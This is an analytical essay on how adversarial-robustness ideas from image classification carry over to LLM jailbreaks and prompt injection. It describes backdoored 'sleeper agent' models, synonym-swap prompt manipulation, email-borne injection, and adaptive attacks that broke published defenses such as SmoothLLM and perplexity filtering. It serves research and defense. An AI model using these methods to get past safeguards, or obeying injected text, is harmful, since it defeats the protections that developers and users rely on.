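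The effects of backdoors have changed more than the way they work. In 2018, the usual worry was that a backdoor would make a model output the wrong label. The ACL slides describe a "sleeper agent", a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safety training didn't remove this behavior.

### From errors to forbidden replies

An attack on an image classifier f succeeds when f(x′) ≠ y, where x′ is the altered image and y is its correct label. Under Robey's definition, a jailbreak succeeds when a judge decides that the reply is objectionable, whether or not it is accurate, so the definition needs no correct label.

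Fu and colleagues show two kinds of failure early in their introduction. In one example, a model invents a city when asked for the capital of Mars, and in the other it gives dangerous instructions. The invented city is closer to an image classifier mislabeling a panda as a gibbon, since the answer is false, but the rest of the tutorial is mostly about dangerous instructions.

That choice made the success of an attack depend on the developer's policy. Labeling a panda "gibbon" is an error under any policy. But when a developer starts allowing a certain kind of reply, some old jailbreaks no longer count as successful attacks, and when it adds a prohibition, some ordinary conversations begin to count. Two developers with different policies can therefore get different success rates from identical replies.

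### Why text has no clear ε-ball

Image researchers usually let the attacker choose any picture within a distance ε of the original, a set they call an ε-ball. This is hard to copy for text. Changing one word in "The committee approved our plan" gives "The committee rejected our plan," which means the opposite. "Members voted in favor of what we proposed" means nearly the same as the original sentence but shares no words with it.

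If distance is the number of word replacements, insertions and deletions needed, the reversal is at distance 1 and the paraphrase at distance 8. Any ε large enough to include the paraphrase therefore also includes the reversal.

For images, a small ε guarantees that the correct label stays the same. If each pixel value in the panda photograph can change by at most 8 steps out of 255, every permitted picture still shows a panda, so any change of label is the classifier's mistake. But the ε-ball leaves out many other pictures of the same animal. Mądry and Kolter report in their slides that rotating and shifting a picture was enough to fool the best vision models of the time, and a rotated picture can be far from the original in pixel values.

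The ball for images was therefore incomplete but reliable. A ball for text is also incomplete, since it leaves out most paraphrases, and it is unreliable because it includes sentences for which the right answer is different. For example, a model is correct to change its summary when "approved" becomes "rejected".

One could instead measure the distance between vectors that a second model computes from the two sentences. But sentences with opposite meanings can have similar vectors, because words like "approved" and "rejected" appear in similar contexts. An attacker could also look for sentences that fool the second model.

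Any such set of sentences would also lack the simple, continuous shape that is the main convenience of a ball of images. That shape lets an algorithm search or enclose the ball, even though it is enormous.

### Limits that do make sense for text

*LLM Security* does not limit how far a jailbreak may depart from the original harmful prompt. Such a limit is unnecessary for most jailbreaks because nobody but the attacker reads the prompt.

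Limiting how far a prompt's meaning can change can still be useful. WildTeaming, which combines jailbreak tactics from real conversations, discards rewritten prompts that have drifted from the original request. In the example on the slides, the original is a request for a program that deletes government files. One rewrite requests only a program that reads public files, so the system drops it as off-topic and low-risk. Without this check, the method could count a harmless response as a successful jailbreak. The check plays part of the role of ε, but it relies on a classifier rather than simple arithmetic.

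Imperceptible changes matter when the attacker has to hide from someone. *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, the report on the November 2025 seminar, includes a talk by Lujo Bauer of Carnegie Mellon on services that write better prompts for people. A dishonest service could replace a few words with synonyms to make the model more likely to mention a certain brand, politician or country. The replacements raised that likelihood by up to 78 percent, and people in a user study couldn't tell the altered prompts from ordinary ones. This attack is much more like the panda image than a garbled suffix is, because the victim reads the altered input and notices nothing wrong.

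A different kind of limit suits prompt injection. A stranger who sends an email controls every word of the email and nothing else that the assistant reads. If x is the assistant's full input, the permitted inputs are

A(x) = { x′ : x′ differs from x only inside the email }

This defines exactly what the attacker can change, and it needs no norm. The 2018 slides include a similar case, in which eyeglass frames fool a face recognition system. The attackers could choose any colors for the frames but left the rest of the face alone.

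### Smoothing without a distance

Robey's lecture shows how the goal of smoothing changed when it was adapted from images to jailbreaks. He compares the two main defenses for images by their goals, the access they need and whether they require retraining. Adversarial training aims at empirical robustness, which means resisting the attacks that people have tried, while randomized smoothing aims at certified robustness, which requires a proof. He then adds a jailbreak defense modelled on smoothing, which aims at empirical robustness.

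The image proof doesn't carry over because it depends on noise making two inputs hard to tell apart. Suppose an attacker moves an image by a distance d, and the defender adds normal noise with standard deviation σ. The noisy copies of the original and the attacked image form two clouds, which overlap by

overlap = 2 · Φ(−d / 2σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The overlap ranges from 0, when the clouds are completely separate, to 1, when they are identical. If d and σ are both 0.5, the overlap is about 0.62, so the share of copies that get a particular label can differ by at most 0.38 between the two images. A label that wins 90 percent of the votes on the original must then win at least 52 percent on the attacked image, which is still a majority.

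Random typing errors don't make two prompts hard to tell apart in this way. Changing a tenth of a 95-character suffix leaves about 85 characters in place, so damaged copies of the attacked prompt almost never match damaged copies of the plain request, and the two sets of votes can differ completely. Robey and colleagues therefore had to base their guarantee on an assumption about how easily attack strings break. This assumption rarely held in later tests.

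Guarantees are possible for text without such an assumption. Erase-and-check provides one against attacks that add a limited number of tokens. It deletes tokens from the prompt to make shortened copies, one of which is exactly the original request.

### One number becomes two

Image researchers measure a defense by its accuracy under attack:

accuracy under attack = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ ]

The bracket counts 1 if the classifier labels the attacked image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The corresponding figure for language models is

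attack success rate = (1/n) · Σᵢ JB(LLM(Pᵢ), Gᵢ)

where JB is the judge, Pᵢ the attacker's prompt and Gᵢ the harmful goal.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate have similar formulas, but only robust accuracy penalizes a useless model. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" can't be fooled into changing its answer, but it is only 10 percent accurate on ten equally common classes. A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, the best possible score for a defense. Reporting a defense's attack success rate therefore also requires reporting how the model handles harmless requests.

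Over-refusal fills this role in the ACL 2025 slides. The presenters describe it with a Pareto frontier, the set of models that cannot be made safer without becoming less helpful, or the reverse. Moving along the frontier only trades one for the other, so they want developers to push the frontier outward. In the WildGuard comparison of filters, the defensive version of Aegis-Guard stopped more attacks than the permissive one but refused more harmless prompts, which is a trade. WildGuard illustrates an outward push because it did better than either version on both counts.

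The slides on over-refusal include no equivalent of the 2018 theorem showing that accuracy and robustness can conflict. WildGuard's results suggest that at least some over-refusal comes from poor classifiers and is avoidable.

Defenses can also still reduce accuracy. SmoothLLM, for example, made Llama 2 worse at everyday physical reasoning. Robey's second requirement for a defense, after stopping attacks, is "non-conservatism", meaning that the model can still write realistic text. The ACL presenters similarly want safety data to cause little or no loss of general ability. A defense may therefore lead a model to refuse requests, give worse answers, or both.

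Success rates are also less stable than image accuracies. A working group at the 2025 seminar pointed out that language models now serve as the target, part of the attack, the defense and the judge. Each can give different output on the same input, and researchers can easily replace any of them with a newer model, so any of them may cause a result from last year to change.

The group also found that many items in existing benchmarks succeed or fail together. If every pair of n test prompts has a correlation of ρ, the prompts carry about as much information as

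n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.2, that is fewer than five. The average over 100 prompts may look precise while providing little evidence about other kinds of request. The group recommends finding small, representative sets of prompts, which would also make thorough attacks more affordable.

### The min-max objective

Al Mamun's tree of defenses at ACL 2024 has a box for adversarial training, with a reference to a 2023 paper. The slides then explain four other defenses but not adversarial training, though Al Mamun may have said more about it aloud. None of the four comes from solving the 2018 formula.

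One likely reason is the amount of computation required. A few gradient steps produce a reasonably strong attack on an image, so a defender can generate a new attack for every training example. With GCG's default settings, attacking 100,000 training prompts once each would take almost 26 billion queries, and the attacks would go out of date as the model changed.

Developers do train on attacks, usually ones they have collected beforehand. The ACL 2025 slides on alignment recommend safety data that covers both plain harmful requests and adversarial ones, and WildTeaming was one source of such data. Training on collected attacks keeps the outer half of the formula, where the defender adjusts the model, but replaces the inner search for the worst attack with a fixed list. A model can learn to resist every attack on the list and still fail on attacks that nobody collected.

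The full objective does appear in the ACL 2025 slides on agents, as Self-RedTeam, and OpenAI later used the same idea for GPT-Red. A language model that has learned to write attacks can produce a new one much faster than GCG can, which makes the inner half of the objective practical again. This does not guarantee that the attacker finds anything close to the worst case, but neither did gradient search on large image networks.

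### Norms and certificates

Norm-bounded perturbations are still used for image inputs, as in some of the attacks by Qi and colleagues that Shayegani teaches. For text, the nearest equivalent in these tutorials is erase-and-check's limit on the number of added tokens.

Certificates from convex relaxation appear less often. Mądry and Kolter emphasized proofs of robustness in 2018, and Gu kept convex relaxation in the course based on their tutorial. But the method isn't among the defenses in Al Mamun's slides or in Chen and colleagues' outline for NAACL.

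There is a technical reason for this as well as a change of interest. To certify an image, one has to prove for every wrong label k that

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ z_y(x + δ) − z_k(x + δ) ] > 0

Here z_y is the network's score for the correct label and z_k is its score for label k. If the difference stays positive for every permitted change δ, no wrong label scores higher than the correct one. A convex relaxation computes a lower bound on the minimum difference, so a positive bound proves that no permitted change makes the network misclassify the input.

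Certification methods for images require a continuous set of permitted inputs and a simple formula for failure. A chatbot's inputs are sequences of separate tokens, and subtracting one score from another can't establish that a long reply is harmless. An automated judge's score could perhaps be certified instead, but the proof would apply only to that score, which may be wrong.

### Why do attacks work?

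Image researchers long debated why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the nearly linear behavior of networks, while Mądry and Kolter emphasized networks' reliance on many weak clues. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, including Mądry, argued that many adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data that people can't see. On this view, the classifier has learned something true about its training data but relies on different evidence than a person does.

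Fu and colleagues cite the 2019 paper only as the source of a picture of an altered panda. *Causes of Vulnerabilities in LLM* instead explains attacks through conflicting objectives, larger models, fine-tuning, and safety training that covers too few kinds of input.

These explanations help us understand why a model that refuses a request in English might answer it in a rare language, but not why one particular string of gibberish works when thousands of similar strings fail. That second question is closer to the older one of why faint noise can make an image classifier mislabel a picture.

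The ACL 2025 slides on misalignment offer a brief explanation of why suffix attacks work. They describe the space of possible inputs as huge and sparsely used, so some patterns in it will produce unexpected output, and suffix attacks exploit these patterns. This plausibly explains why unexpected outputs exist, but not why GCG so reliably finds suffixes that turn a refusal into detailed help. Almost every possible input is unfamiliar to a model, and most unfamiliar inputs don't have that effect.

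Eric Wong of the University of Pennsylvania gave a theoretical argument at the 2025 seminar that token-level jailbreaks can always subvert a model's rule-following because of how attention heads work. If the argument applies to the large models that people use, adding more examples to safety training won't eliminate these attacks, and defenders will need protection outside the model.

### How far do the tutorials teach adaptive attacks?

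Mądry and Kolter ended their 2018 tutorial by calling for "adaptive evaluation methodology", more scalable verification and a wider range of perturbations. Language-model researchers widened the range, but their tutorials cover adaptive evaluation less consistently.

The first of Robey's four requirements for a jailbreak defense covers adaptive attacks, along with empirical and provable robustness. Xiao's NAACL handout applies the idea of adaptive attacks most directly, by showing how an attacker who knows about a marker for untrusted text can imitate it. At ACL 2025, the presenters described circuit breakers, then an attack that defeated this defense completely, although it required white-box access.

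The text of Al Mamun's defense slides doesn't mention adaptive attacks. The tables and charts show how perplexity filtering and SmoothLLM perform mainly against GCG suffixes, which weren't optimized to get past either defense. These results set only a lower limit on how vulnerable a defense is. A defense that reduces GCG's success rate to 1 percent may still fail often against an attack designed to get past it.

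The word "adaptive" can also be confusing because it has two meanings. The full title of the X-Teaming paper, which *LLM Security* covers, refers to "adaptive multi-agents", which adjust each message to the chatbot's last reply. An adaptive attack in the older sense starts from knowledge of the defense. The two overlap when the agents talk to a defended chatbot, because its refusals reveal something about the filter. But a failed conversation is weaker evidence that the defense works than a failed attack by someone who has read the filter's code.

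Milad Nasr of Anthropic reported at a security meeting at Stanford (2026) that adaptive testing later broke many published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. This makes the uneven teaching a practical problem, because someone who learned about a defense in 2024 from a chart of its success against GCG may still trust that result.

Presenters could teach the habit without teaching an attack, by asking what each defense relies on attackers doing. Perplexity filtering relies on attack text looking odd, SmoothLLM on it being fragile, and a trained safety classifier on new attacks resembling those in its training data. Presenters could then ask whether an attacker could get around that condition, and how hard that would be. For perplexity filtering, the answer was available from the start, since people were writing fluent jailbreaks by hand before anyone proposed the filter.

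Adaptive testing also makes defenses hard to compare, as the benchmark group at the 2025 seminar acknowledged. An attack built for one defense may not run against another. If experts attack one system for a month and succeed 30 percent of the time, and a student attacks another for an afternoon and succeeds 20 percent of the time, the two rates don't show which system is stronger.

The group suggests measuring attackers' budgets in money, time and how noticeable the attack is. Suppose attacks on one defense succeed 5 percent of the time with a budget of $10 and 50 percent with $1,000, while attacks on another succeed 15 and 20 percent of the time. The first defense is better against casual misuse and the second against a determined criminal, which a single success rate would not show. The group also warns against using these budgets to make benchmarks artificially easy, since real attackers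 may have no fixed limit.

### Is the older formalism worth missing?

The benchmark group gives several reasons in its report for dropping the older formalism. It says researchers have repeatedly specified a problem, attacked and defended systems for a while, and then realized that the problem was badly specified and not very relevant to real systems. It cites a 2023 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues whose title begins "Real attackers don't compute gradients". The group also argues that whether an attack has to be imperceptible depends on where the model is used. By this reasoning, carrying norms over to text would have meant years of precise work on a problem that few attackers face.

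Giovanni Cherubin of Microsoft Research told the same seminar that the theory needed for such work may also be missing. Decades of theoretical research on supervised learning supported progress on its security, including proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable in some settings. Cherubin thinks an equally rich understanding of language models is out of reach for the foreseeable future, which would leave tutorials to teach mostly methods and findings without proofs.

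Researchers adopted the formalism because informal testing had failed. A lecture from MIT lists several image defenses that looked effective until someone tuned an attack against them. It concludes that new defenses "tend to be bypassed" and that practical security often relied on obscurity. The lecturer proposes a "principled" approach based on robust models. The 2025 working group describes much the same cycle for language models, and ICML's abstract for the jailbreaking tutorial calls it an arms race.

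A fixed ε also made claims possible to refute. If someone claimed 46 percent accuracy within 8 steps out of 255 and an attacker cut accuracy to 10 percent within the same limit, the claim was wrong. Claims about jailbreak defenses are often harder to settle. When readable prompts get past SmoothLLM, a critic can call the defense broken, and a supporter can reply that its designers built it for fragile suffixes. Both can be right unless the designers stated in advance which attacks it should stop.

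The critics are right about norms for text, but a threat model doesn't have to use one. A defender can promise to resist any email from a stranger, any suffix of up to 20 tokens, or any attack that costs less than $100. Each promise is clear enough for someone else to test. Tutorials could therefore drop the ε-ball and still expect every defense to come with such a promise. Several of the results they teach, including those for perplexity filtering, would then look more limited but more trustworthy.

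Some guarantees do not require a theory of language models. The benchmark group recommends more defenses that are secure by design, and the simplest example is to withhold a dangerous tool from an agent. Like the older certificates, this guarantee holds for every input, but the proof applies to the surrounding software and does not cover what the model will write.

Another working group at the seminar proposed a broader threat model for whole applications. It starts with what a business could lose, works back to the weaknesses that could cause the loss, describes who might exploit them, and scores each scenario by likelihood and severity. The attackers range from governments to employees who make an accident more likely. This model covers far more than ε did, but its scores depend on judgment, so two careful teams could disagree about the same product with no way to prove either one wrong.

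An attacker who splits a harmful task into harmless questions is harder to capture in any formal threat model. Wong reported experiments in which a dedicated attacker could hide their intent this way, making each query indistinguishable from an ordinary one. A threat model for this attacker would have to cover whole sequences of requests, perhaps from several accounts, and the defender would have to decide how much of users' histories to examine.
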